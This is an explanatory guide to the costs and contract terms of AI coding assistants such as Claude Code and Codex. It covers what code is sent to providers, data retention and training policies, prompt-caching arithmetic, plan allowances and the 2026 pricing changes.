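# Choosing between subscription, enterprise and API terms for AI coding assistants: cost, data retention and training on code

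## What a coding assistant sends, and the terms it can be sent under

AI coding assistants use a large language model to read, write and change source code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work from a terminal, a code editor or a browser. GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor do much the same job with models from several companies. The models run on servers, so the assistant has to send any code it works on from the developer's computer to the provider, the company that operates the models.

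Developers can pay for the same assistant with a monthly subscription, through a seat that an employer buys, or by the amount of text the model processes. The choice determines both the price and the contract terms. With one kind of account, a provider may keep a coding session for years and train new models on it, while with another it deletes the session after a month and is not allowed to train on it.

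### One request, followed from the terminal

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Along with that sentence, the first request sent from the machine contains Claude Code's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the text of CLAUDE.md, a file of project notes that developers write for the assistant. OpenAI's Codex adds the path of the current folder, which on many machines includes the user's login name. The sample path in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a company engineer's account of the tool, begins with "/Users/mbolin".

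The model cannot run anything itself, so it returns a call to run the test command, and Claude Code runs it on the developer's computer. Three tests fail, and Claude Code sends a second request that includes the test output. The model replies with a call to read two files, `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts`, and the third request includes the full contents of both. The model then returns an edit and a command to run the tests again. The tests pass, Claude Code sends a fourth request with that result, and the model returns a closing sentence with no tool call, which ends the loop.

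Each of these requests contains everything in the ones before it. The model keeps no memory between requests, so, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the tool re-sends the whole conversation every time. By the end of this small job the provider has received the instruction four times, the failing test output three times and the two source files twice. (Anthropic's documentation counts each round trip as a "turn". OpenAI uses the same word for the whole stretch from the developer's message to the final answer.)

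A coding assistant can access much more than it sends. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the tool as having access to every file in the folder and its subfolders, any command the developer could run, and the state of the git repository, including uncommitted changes. A file's text goes to the provider only when it enters the conversation, either because the model requests the file or because a command prints part of it. Command output is easier to overlook. For example, a test run that prints its environment variables on failure sends them along with the error.

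The developer doesn't necessarily approve each step, either. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer before it edits files or runs shell commands. In Auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, without prompting the developer. Claude Code can also start subagents, which are separate model sessions that handle part of a task. The main conversation receives only a summary from each subagent, not the files it read, but each subagent sends its own requests.

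### Tokens, context and caching

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, pieces a few characters long that each correspond to a number in the model's vocabulary. Providers measure and bill use in tokens. The context is everything the model receives with a request (instructions, the conversation so far, file contents, command output). The context window is the most that one request can hold, including the model's reply. When a session nears that limit, Claude Code and Codex compact it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute. Claude Code uses a written summary, and has to send the full history once more to generate it.

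The total grows quickly because each request re-sends the earlier conversation. If each step of a task adds 2,000 tokens, the tenth request contains 20,000 and the fiftieth contains 100,000. Together, the fifty requests contain 2,550,000 tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The total for *n* steps of *k* tokens each is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length.

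Prompt caching keeps the computing from growing the same way. The provider's servers save the results of processing a request. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the servers reuse those results and process only what is new, and the provider bills the reused part at a lower price. Each model has its own cache, so a developer who switches models halfway through a long session pays the full rate for the new model to process the whole conversation again. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), caching is what makes long sessions feasible.

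A cache stores data, which matters to a company whose contract forbids storage. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache holds intermediate numerical results and cryptographic hashes of the content, but not the raw text. An entry expires after five minutes by default unless another request uses it, and customers can pay more to extend that period to an hour.

Besides the model's lack of memory, Bolin gives another reason for Codex to resend the whole conversation with every request. Doing so makes it simple to support zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs once it has replied, because the provider doesn't need to store the conversation between requests. OpenAI's API, the interface through which software calls a model directly, has an option that lets a program send only the newest part of a conversation and point back to the previous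 response, but OpenAI then has to store that response. As of January 2026, Codex did not use this option.

### When the repository moves too

In all of these cases, the commands run on the developer's own machine, which is all that "local" means in the providers' documentation. The model still runs remotely. With cloud tasks, the commands run remotely too. A developer submits a task from a browser or phone. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, Anthropic then clones the GitHub repository onto a virtual machine it manages, runs any setup script, and lets the model edit and test there until it pushes a branch to GitHub for review. Companies can route these sessions to their own machines instead. Otherwise the provider holds a copy of the repository, whereas a local session would have sent it only the files that the task touched.

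Claude Code sometimes uploads more than the developer might expect. If a developer starts a cloud session from a folder with no git remote, or from a GitHub repository that lacks Anthropic's GitHub app, Claude Code uploads a package of the local repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* as of late November 2026, the package for a full clone includes the history of every branch and uncommitted changes to tracked files. That history still contains any password that someone committed and later deleted. On macOS, Linux and WSL (Linux running inside Windows), Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names look like credentials, such as `.env`, but on native Windows it uploads them. It doesn't upload untracked files on any system, and it reduces a repository over 100 MB first to the current branch and then to a single snapshot.

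A developer who connects GitHub with the terminal command `/web-setup` sends Anthropic a GitHub token, which the company stores encrypted. The developer's cloud sessions can then open any repository the token can access.

Codex Cloud works the same way on computers that OpenAI manages. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool has a cloud option that runs commands in temporary Linux environments that GitHub hosts, according to its *About cloud and local sandboxes*. Remote Control sessions in Claude Code are local, because the work happens on the developer's own machine even though the developer steers from a phone.

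Cloud execution also limits how customers can pay. Claude Code's cloud sessions require a claude.ai account, so a developer who signs in with an API key or through another company's cloud cannot start one. Organisations with zero data retention cannot start one either. Codex Cloud requires a ChatGPT sign-in.

### Four routes, and the contract on each

The same `auth.ts` file can reach the same model by four routes. The table is based on Anthropic's descriptions of its own terms and, for Codex, on OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, as of October 2026.

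| Route | Claude Code | Codex | Governing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal subscription | Free, Pro or Max account | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus or Pro account | Anthropic's Consumer Terms; OpenAI's Terms of Use and Privacy Policy |
| Business or enterprise seat | Team or Enterprise account | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu account | Anthropic's Commercial Terms; OpenAI's services agreement for business customers |
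| API key | Key from the Claude Console | Key from the OpenAI Platform | The same commercial contracts as for seats |
| Cloud platform or third-party editor | Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry | Any compatible service named in the tool's settings | The customer's agreement with the company that resells the model |

Ultra, a newer Claude plan for individuals, belongs in the first row.

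The terms can change while the tool looks the same. According to OpenAI's *Authentication* (May 2026), the sign-in method in Codex determines which data-handling policies apply. A ChatGPT login applies the settings of the ChatGPT workspace, and an API key applies those of the API organisation. If the command-line tool finds no valid login, it defaults to the ChatGPT login. A developer with a personal ChatGPT account and a company API key can therefore send the same repository under two different contracts.

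A freelance developer who buys an Anthropic API key gets commercial terms, just as a company does. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern the use of API keys and form an agreement with "you or the organization" that "you" represent, although the services are "not for consumer use". Changes to these terms take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them and are not retroactive.

Buying through a reseller takes more care because two companies are involved. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the model runs on the cloud company's infrastructure. On Microsoft Foundry, as of September 2026, it runs on either Microsoft's or Anthropic's, depending on the hosting option. Anthropic may still receive a little traffic from customers who never signed up with it. In May 2026, Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages checked each site's hostname against a blocklist on Anthropic's servers, whichever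 company supplied the model, unless the customer switched the check off. The check sent only the hostname, not the full page address or the page's contents.

The company that makes a third-party editor usually holds the API contract. Under Anthropic's Commercial Terms, that company is the "Customer", the developer is one of its "Users", and whatever the developer submits counts as the Customer's content. Anthropic therefore makes its promises to the editor company. What the editor company may do with the code depends on its own terms with the developer, and a developer who reads only the model provider's policy will miss those terms. The editor company cannot avoid this arrangement by using the developer's Claude subscription, because Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids third-party products to route requests through their users' personal plans.

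The split between consumer and commercial terms reflects a distinction in data protection law between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. On personal plans the provider is generally the controller, and uses the data as its privacy policy and the user's settings allow. On commercial plans the roles change. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), which forms part of its Commercial Terms, makes the customer the controller and allows Anthropic to process personal data only to provide or maintain its services and in line with the customer's documented instructions.

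The distinction between controller and processor matters less for source code than it seems to, because those roles apply to *personal* data, such as the author names in a commit log or real customers' addresses in a test file. An ordinary function contains no personal data, so its protection comes from the contract, in which Anthropic agrees to keep customer content confidential and not to train models on it. OpenAI makes a similar commitment by default in its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and customers of either company can opt in to sharing data. A processor also keeps some discretion. When a commercial agreement ends, Anthropic has 30 days to delete the customer's data, but it may keep whatever it needs to settle a dispute, meet a legal duty or combat harmful use.

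### Stored, read, trained on

People who ask whether an assistant is "private" are usually asking about retention, access and training. Retention is whether the provider keeps prompts and outputs after replying, and for how long. Access is whether employees or automated systems may look at them. Training is whether prompts, code and outputs are used to build later models. Providers address these separately, often in different documents.

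Claude Code occasionally asks the developer to rate a session, and the rating alone sends no code. It may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the developer selects "Yes", Claude Code uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents and the raw session log. It removes known patterns of API keys and tokens, but not source code or file contents. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* (May 2026), the company keeps the upload for up to six months and cannot train models on it. This applies even to personal accounts whose owners allow training on other sessions.

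Automated reading doesn't depend on storage either. On some Claude models, a safety classifier checks requests as they arrive, before any copy is kept. If it flags one, Claude Code may re-run the request on a different model.

The same conversation can be sent under different terms. A developer might decline the survey's request but then report a bad session with `/feedback`, which also sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. As of May 2026, Anthropic kept those reports for five years and could use them to improve its products and services.

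## Estimating what one developer's use costs

On a metered account, the provider charges for every request, including the earlier conversation that the assistant re-sends each time. Caching cuts the price of this re-sent text so much that it can cost less than the model's replies. Caching also makes the bill hard to guess from the number of messages or hours worked. An estimate needs four token counts and four prices. A subscriber can use the same calculation to find what a month of flat-rate work would have cost on an API key.

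### The four parts of a metered bill

With prices in dollars per million tokens, a session costs

(*U* × input price + *W* × cache-write price + *R* × cache-read price + *O* × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

*U* is input that the provider processes at the ordinary rate without caching it. *W* is input that it also writes to the cache, at a somewhat higher rate. *R* is input that it re-reads from the cache, at a much lower rate. *O* is everything the model writes, including its reasoning ("thinking"), which providers bill as output even when the developer sees little of it.

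Anthropic's API returns these counts with every response. The `input_tokens` field covers only *U*, the text after the last point marked for caching. In a long coding session that number can be close to zero, so a developer who logs only this field will conclude that the work is almost free.

The sum in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* is the same without the write term, and OpenAI doesn't charge for cache writes when Codex runs on a business ChatGPT account's credits. It does charge for them on the API. These were the standard API prices in early December 2026, per million tokens, from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models*:

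| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |

The cache write price covers five minutes of storage on the Claude models and thirty minutes on the GPT models. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache at twice the input price ($16 on Fable 5.2), and OpenAI sells a twelve-hour cache at two and a half times the input price ($20 on Astra).

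### A session of 100 requests

Suppose a fairly long session on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, takes 100 requests. The first request contains 40,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, project notes and source files. The context then grows steadily to 240,000 tokens in the last request, which is nearly a million characters at Anthropic's rough rate of four characters per token. The model writes 1,000 tokens per request, or 100,000 in total.

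The average request holds 140,000 tokens, so the assistant sends 14 million over 100 requests. Only 240,000 of these are new tokens, which the provider writes to the cache once. It reads the other 13.76 million from the cache.

- Cache writes: 240,000 tokens at $10 per million come to $2.40.
- Cache reads: 13.76 million at $0.20 come to $2.75.
- Output: 100,000 at $40 come to $4.00.

With caching, the total is $9.15, ignoring the small amount of uncached input. Without caching, Anthropic would charge the full rate of $8 per million tokens on all 14 million input tokens, or $112, and output would bring the bill to $116.

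Some companies could end up paying for input without the caching discount. Many route their developers' traffic through a gateway, a server of their own that logs and forwards requests. According to Anthropic, if the gateway strips out the markers that request caching, the entire conversation history is billed as uncached input on every turn. The assistant still answers normally, so the problem can go unnoticed until the invoice arrives. Claude Code's `/usage` command shows the session's cache hit ratio, which is worth checking the first time anyone uses a new gateway.

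The same token counts on the other models give these totals:

| Model | Writes | Reads | Output | Total | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.40 | $2.75 | $4.00 | $9.15 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.20 | $2.75 | $2.00 | $5.95 | $58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.60 | $1.38 | $1.00 | $2.98 | $29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.40 | $5.50 | $4.00 | $11.90 | $116 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.60 | $1.38 | $1.00 | $2.98 | $29 |

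Opus 5.5's input and output prices are half of Fable's, but its cache read price is the same, so the session costs only 35% less. Astra's prices match Fable's except for cache reads, which cost twice as much and add $2.75 to the session. Comparing only input and output prices would miss both differences.

The table assumes that every model needs the same number of requests and tokens to do the job, which is unlikely. At these prices, Sonnet could use three times as many tokens as Fable and still cost slightly less. Beyond roughly that ratio, Sonnet costs more, even before counting the developer's time.

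For Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, Anthropic charges $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output when the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens, and five times as much when it is longer. The session passes 100,000 tokens after the thirtieth request and costs about $0.90, nearly all of it for the later requests. Clearing or compacting the conversation before then therefore matters far more on Haiku than on the other Claude models, which have no surcharge for long prompts. OpenAI has added a similar surcharge on some models. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, it doubled the input and cache rates on prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This session stays just under that threshold.

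### Where the estimate can go wrong

Output is now the largest item on Fable's bill, at 44%, and the hardest to predict. Anthropic warns that the default thinking budget can run to tens of thousands of tokens per request, depending on the model. The 1,000 tokens assumed above suit short steps such as reading a file or running a test. If the model wrote three times as much, the extra output would add $8, and the context would grow faster because recent Claude models keep earlier thinking in the conversation. Lowering Claude Code's `/effort` setting reduces output, but also somewhat reduces quality on hard problems.

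Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a much lower figure in its example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5. The session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.705, or $0.525 with caching. Both totals include an $0.08 charge for running time on Anthropic's hosted agent service. The arithmetic is right, but the token counts are very low for an assistant that re-sends its context. A session that opens at 40,000 tokens passes 50,000 total input tokens on its second request. The cached figure also leaves out the charge for writing the cache.

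Several things can raise the total. Web searches cost $10 per thousand at both companies, plus the cost of the tokens in the text they return. Fast mode, which makes Fable 5.2 respond up to 2.5 times faster, doubles every price, so the session would cost about $18.30. Requiring Anthropic to run the model only in the United States adds 10% to the bill. Parallel work probably raises the total most. Anthropic estimates that agent teams, in which several copies of Claude Code work together, use about seven times the tokens of a standard session when the teammates work in plan mode. With the same mix of tokens, the $9.15 session would cost about $64.

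Prices have also changed quickly, mostly downward. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 for input, $50 for output and $1 for cache reads. At those prices the worked session would have cost $21.76, including $13.76 for cache reads. In September Anthropic kept the same base prices for Fable 5.1 but cut the price of cache reads by 75%, which lowered the session's cost to $11.44. Axios expected the cut to make long-running agents cheaper to operate (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). With Fable 5.2, Anthropic also cut the base prices to $8 and $40, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

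OpenAI's prices also fell. The same 100 requests cost $21.76 on GPT-6 Astra and $11.90 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Over the summer, OpenAI had already cut prices for its GPT-5.6 models, including an 80% cut for the small Luna model, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a thread on its developer forum. Some of these reductions are promotions with an end date. A budget calculated in June is of little use in December, but the token counts behind it are worth keeping because they can be multiplied by the new prices.

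### What a break costs

The worked session assumes the developer never pauses long enough for the cache to expire. If it does expire, the provider has to process the whole context again and charges for writing it to the cache a second time.

On Fable 5.2, the last request of the session reads about 238,000 tokens from the cache for less than five cents. If the cache has expired by then, writing the 240,000 tokens again costs $2.40, roughly fifty times as much. Even a one-line question incurs this charge, because the price depends on the length of the conversation so far.

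How long a developer can pause before the cache expires depends on the account. Claude Code requests a one-hour cache for the main conversation while a Claude subscriber is within the plan's allowance. The cache drops to five minutes once the subscriber uses up the allowance and pays with usage credits, and five minutes is also the default on an API key or a cloud platform. Subagents get a five-minute cache on every kind of account unless the developer changes the setting.

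The five-minute cache can expire while the developer is still working. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of a request, so a reply that takes four minutes to generate leaves about one minute to send the next request. If the model starts a test suite that takes six minutes, the cache will have expired before Claude Code sends the results back.

Suppose an API-key user lets the cache expire four times during the session, when the context holds 80,000, 120,000, 160,000 and 200,000 tokens. Each time, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to write the context to the cache again, instead of $0.20 per million to read it. That adds $5.49, bringing the cost of the session to $14.64.

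The user could instead set `promptCacheTtl` to `1h`, which gives the main conversation a one-hour cache on an API key too. Writing the 240,000 tokens at $16 per million rather than $10 adds $1.44, and the session costs $10.59 however many short pauses it contains. On these numbers, the longer cache pays for itself after a single pause of between five minutes and an hour, if the context has passed about 147,000 tokens by then. For quick jobs without pauses, it only adds to the cost.

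One user's logs support the one-hour limit. *Claude Code prompt caching explained*, a newsletter post, reports that 96% to 99% of each request came from the cache when the user had waited up to an hour since the previous message, and 10% after longer gaps. The logs cover only one account, but they fit Anthropic's documentation. They are also consistent with the worked session, in which 98% of the input tokens are cache reads.

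A subscriber doesn't pay extra when the cache expires, but the extra processing counts against the allowance. This explains the common complaint that the first message after lunch uses a surprising share of the five-hour limit. Anthropic gives the same explanation for sessions that use far more of the allowance than the developer's activity suggests. A task scheduled inside an idle session can also use up the allowance, because it sends the full context every time it runs.

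Compacting the conversation before the break avoids most of this. While the cache is warm, the summary request reads the history at the low rate, about five cents for 240,000 tokens on Fable, plus the cost of writing the summary. After the cache expires, the same command processes the history as uncached input, which costs $1.92. People are most likely to think of compacting when they return to an old session, which is when it costs the most. On Pro and Max plans, Claude Code offers to resume a large old session from a summary. If the next task is unrelated to the last one, the user can run `/clear`, which costs nothing and starts a new conversation with the 40,000 tokens of setup.

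Changing some settings has the same effect as a break. Fast mode keeps its own cache, so turning it on costs least at the start of a session. A developer who turns it on late pays to process the entire conversation again, at the doubled rates. For people who use an API key or a subscription, changing the effort level no longer invalidates the cache on the Claude 5.5 models or on Fable 5.1 and later. It still does on most older models.

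### How many sessions a flat plan has to cover

Dividing the price of a plan by the price of a session gives the number of sessions at which metered use would cost as much as the plan.

| Model | One session | $20 buys | $100 buys | $200 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9.15 | 2.2 | 10.9 | 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.95 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.98 | 6.7 | 33.6 | 67.2 |
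| GPT-6.2 Astra | $11.90 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

Anthropic lists Claude Pro at $20 a month in the United States, with a discount for paying yearly. Its *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Pro at $200 and $500. ChatGPT Plus launched in 2023 at $20.

A developer who runs one Opus session like this every working day would spend about $119 over 20 days on an API key, more than the price of Max. Someone who runs three a month would spend about $18, slightly less than the price of Pro, though Pro also includes the chat service.

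It is harder to tell whether a plan covers that many sessions, because Anthropic doesn't state its allowances in tokens. Its plan comparison lists Pro's allowance as "1x" per five hours and per week, and Max's as 5x for both. Ultra has 10x per week and, for verified accounts, no five-hour limit. Anthropic doesn't define the base quantity for these multiples, and the number of messages they allow depends on the length of the conversation, the attached files and the model.

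Max costs five times as much as Pro and includes five times the use, so upgrading brings no discount on usage. Ultra would cost the same per unit of weekly allowance at $200 a month, so it offers a discount on that allowance only if its current price is lower.

The usage multiples have also changed meaning. An earlier version of the Max plan had two tiers, which Anthropic described as five times Pro's usage per five-hour session for $100 and twenty times for $200. Ultra's current 10x refers to weekly usage, so it isn't directly comparable with the old 20x.

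Access to the most capable models also differs by plan. On Claude Pro, Fable is available only with usage credits, so the $20 covers no Fable sessions and the 2.2 in the table is just a price comparison. On Max and Ultra, Fable can use at most half of the weekly limit. OpenAI seems to have been more generous at the lower end. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of computing services, reported in October that Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

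Timing also matters, because Claude's weekly allowance resets at a fixed time and Pro and Max have a five-hour limit as well. A developer who fits a month's work into two long days may reach both limits, while a colleague who spreads the same work over the month reaches neither. Claude Code and ordinary Claude chat share the same allowance. Anthropic also reserves the right to add weekly, monthly or per-model limits at its discretion, so subscribers can't count on having the same capacity every month.

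Since autumn 2026, Anthropic's plan comparison has listed monthly Claude API credits of $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra. At list prices, $100 covers almost eleven of the Fable sessions, in addition to those covered by the plan's allowance. A subscriber who already pays for API use elsewhere should subtract these credits from the plan's price before comparing it with metered API pricing.

GitHub and Cursor have measured use of their individual plans in other units. In 2025, GitHub's $10 Copilot Pro plan included 300 "premium requests" a month, and GitHub counted the developer's prompts, not the model's tool calls. A session in which five prompts led to 100 model requests would have used five premium requests on a standard model, however long the context grew. Cursor's $20 Pro plan that year included $20 of model use at API prices, which converts directly into sessions using the table's first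 column. Both plans' terms should be checked against the companies' current ones before they go into a budget.

A subscriber can measure what an allowance is worth with the `/usage` command in Claude Code, which shows how much of the five-hour and weekly limits remains, along with the session's token counts and a dollar figure at list prices. Anthropic notes that this figure is unrelated to a subscriber's bill, but it can be used to value the allowance. To take invented numbers, if a session with a list price of $6 uses 5% of the weekly limit, the full weekly allowance is worth about $120 of metered use, or some $520 a month. The result will be rough, and it needs a few sessions on the model the developer actually uses, because different models draw on the limit at different rates. Work on another device or in the chat app during the test would skew the result, since it draws on the same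 allowance.

### What developers spend on average

Anthropic says Claude Code costs an average of around $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month across its enterprise customers. The cost stays below $30 per active day for 90% of users.

The daily and monthly figures are consistent if developers use the tool on roughly 12 to 19 days a month. At the cost of the worked session, $13 pays for about one and a half sessions on Fable 5.2, two on Opus 5.5 or four on Sonnet 5.5. A team of 50 should expect to spend $7,500 to $12,500 a month and to have about five developers whose active days cost more than $30. A developer who spends that much on 20 days a month costs over $600, so a budget based on the average cost per developer may need a separate line for a few heavy users.

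OpenAI says Codex costs an average of roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month, and that costs vary a great deal with the model, the number of copies running at once, automations and fast mode. This range is lower than Anthropic's, but it is weak evidence that Codex is cheaper. Neither company says which models its customers used or what work they did, and neither dates its data, in a year when prices fell several times. Both companies are selling the product, but they have the best records of what customers spend, so their figures are a reasonable starting point for a budget.

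By Anthropic's average, an enterprise developer's metered use costs more than a Max subscription. Max might not cover that much use, for the reasons above, and the average includes both people whose use would exceed any individual plan and people who hardly open the tool.

Anthropic advises companies to start with a small pilot group and measure its usage. It is useful to record the four token counts, the model, and how many days each person used the tool. On any kind of account, Claude Code can export each user's token counts to the company's own monitoring system. A pilot should run for at least a few weeks so that it includes some ordinary days, because people experiment heavily in the first few days.

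Anthropic says unexpectedly high API spending usually comes from long, uncleared sessions and an expensive model left as the default. In the worked session, the choice of model appears to matter more. Splitting the session into two of 50 requests, each growing from 40,000 to 140,000 tokens, lowers the cost on Fable 5.2 by $0.61, from $9.15 to $8.54. Running the original session on Opus 5.5 instead saves $3.20. Clearing saves more when a developer on an API key pauses often, because the developer pays for the whole conversation again each time the cache expires.

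## Paying beyond the allowance: usage credits, seats and metered contracts

A developer who reaches the limit of a flat-rate Claude plan can wait for it to reset, switch to another model, buy usage credits or sign in with an API key. Credits and API keys cost the same per token at list prices, but an API key can put the work under a different contract. Companies choose between seats that include an allowance and metered contracts that charge for every token.

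### At the limit

Claude Code warns subscribers as they approach a limit. If they reach the five-hour limit in the middle of a response, the tool may keep working briefly to finish the step, and that extra use counts toward the weekly limit. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*, Pro subscribers get this extension at most once a week and Max subscribers get it each time they reach the limit, though Anthropic is still rolling it out. The extension doesn't cover new messages sent after the limit is reached.

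Switching models helps only with some limits. All Claude models share the five-hour and weekly limits, so when Claude Code shows a "session limit" or "weekly limit" message, switching to a cheaper model won't restore access. If the message is about one model, such as Opus, or if a Max subscriber has used up the separate weekly limit for Fable, the other models still work. Waiting for a limit to reset is free, but it can take up to five hours for the session limit and several days for the weekly one.

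Usage credits let the developer continue at once after reaching the plan's usage limit. A subscriber turns them on under Settings > Usage, adds a payment method, sets a monthly spend limit (or chooses "unlimited") and buys a balance. Requests beyond the usage limit then go through at standard API rates, and the notice in Claude Code changes to "Now using credits". According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, this continues until the subscriber reaches the spend limit or, if auto-reload is off, until the balance runs out. With auto-reload on and the spend limit set to unlimited, a long-running agent can keep running up charges overnight. The spend limit is also easy to undo, because Claude Code offers to raise or remove it in the terminal when a Pro or Max subscriber reaches it with credits left.

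Pausing also costs more while you are using credits, because the prompt cache expires sooner. Setting `ENABLE_PROMPT_CACHING_1H=1` keeps the one-hour cache, but writing to it costs more.

A Pro subscriber who uses up the allowance every week can upgrade to Max instead of buying credits. Max costs $80 a month more than Pro, and $80 of credits pays for about nine sessions like the worked example on Fable 5.2, or thirteen on Opus 5.5. Anyone who regularly spends more than $80 a month on credits would do better on Max, which includes five times Pro's allowance.

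Subscribers can buy credits at a discount. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* listed $50 of credits for $45, $250 for $200 and $1,000 for $700, with a monthly cap of $2,000 in bundles on individual plans and $3,000 on Team plans. With the $1,000 bundle's 30% discount, the worked Fable session costs $6.41, less than the same tokens on an API key at list price. However, Anthropic generally doesn't refund credits, and a subscriber who cancels can use the remaining balance only after resuming a paid plan. Credits that individuals buy from 7 December 2026 generally expire after 12 months, while those bought earlier don't expire.

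To use an API key instead, the developer opens an account on the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers, and buys credits there. These credits are a separate balance and expire after a year. If the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is set on the machine, perhaps for another project, Claude Code uses that key and Anthropic charges for every token, even if the subscription has allowance left.

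### How Anthropic rationed Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limit on the model at no extra cost. It originally planned to remove Fable from subscriptions after this promotion and sell it only at API prices, but in July it decided to keep Fable in the more expensive plans. Since 20 July, Max subscribers and people with premium Team seats have been able to use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit. Pro subscribers and people with standard Team seats have had to pay for it with usage credits.

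Anthropic acknowledged that it had struggled to manage demand for Fable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Commentators attributed the change of plan to competition. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) argued that the original plan came from concern about computing capacity. He thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder put GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at a third of Fable's for similar performance. The competitive motive is the commentators' inference, but it fits the timing.

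The new rules were less generous than "half of the weekly limit" suggests. A temporary usage bonus ended at the same time, which cut limits by 33%, so Max subscribers kept the same share of a smaller total. Fable also uses up the allowance faster than other models. The half is a maximum, and Fable shares the weekly limit with other models, so a Max subscriber who has already used 70% of the week's allowance on Opus has at most 30% left for Fable.

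Pro subscribers received a one-time credit of $100, and Team plans received $100 per standard seat, up to $2,500 per organisation. At Fable 5's prices that summer, $100 paid for between four and five of the worked sessions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, subscribers had to claim the credit by 2 August and spend it by 17 September. Claiming it also switched on usage credits for the account. When the free credit ran out, usage drew on any other credits the subscriber held, including auto-reload purchases, without a separate message.

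According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the same division applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, except that eligible plans get some extra Fable use for a limited time after the 5.2 launch. For people on credits, the price cuts since July have mattered more than the plan rules, because they have more than halved the cost of the worked session.

Subscribers have little contractual protection against changes like this. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company must give 30 days' notice before it raises a subscription's price, and it can't raise the price during a term the subscriber has already paid for. It may change a plan's content and features without these limits, so the models in a one-year Pro subscription could change before the year ends.

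### OpenAI and GitHub switch to tokens

OpenAI used to charge business customers for Codex in credits per message, using an average for each model. In April 2026 it introduced Codex-only seats with no monthly fee or rate limits, billed by token usage. It also cut the price of a standard ChatGPT Business seat on annual billing from $25 to $20 a month (OpenAI, *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026). Since 24 June, Business workspaces haven't been able to add Codex-only seats, though they can keep existing ones.

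Most customers on credit-based plans now pay by the token, but a small group of Enterprise customers remains on the old rates until OpenAI migrates them. Per million tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 200 credits for input, 10 for cached input and 1,000 for output. OpenAI's dollar prices for the same model imply that a credit is worth about four cents.

At these rates the worked session uses about 286 credits on Astra, or $11.42. On the old rates, Astra averaged 9 credits per message, so a session with five prompts would have cost about 45. The comparison is rough because the old figures are averages and the cost varied with the size of the task, so a session this long would probably have cost more. Still, token billing charges for all 100 model requests behind the five prompts. OpenAI says a typical Codex task on GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model, uses 2 to 15 credits, while the worked session would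 use 71 on that model.

Standard Business seats use their included limits first and then draw on the workspace's shared credits, if it has bought any. Codex-only seats need credits from the first request. Signing in with ChatGPT avoids OpenAI's surcharge on long prompts, which gives it a price advantage in long sessions. For API-key users, the surcharge also raises the output price by half on some models.

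GitHub made a similar change to Copilot. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that AI Credits, priced at each model's API rates, would replace premium requests from 1 June. It explained that a quick question and an autonomous session lasting hours could cost the user the same, and that GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the long sessions. GitHub (2026) confirmed on 1 June that the new billing was live.

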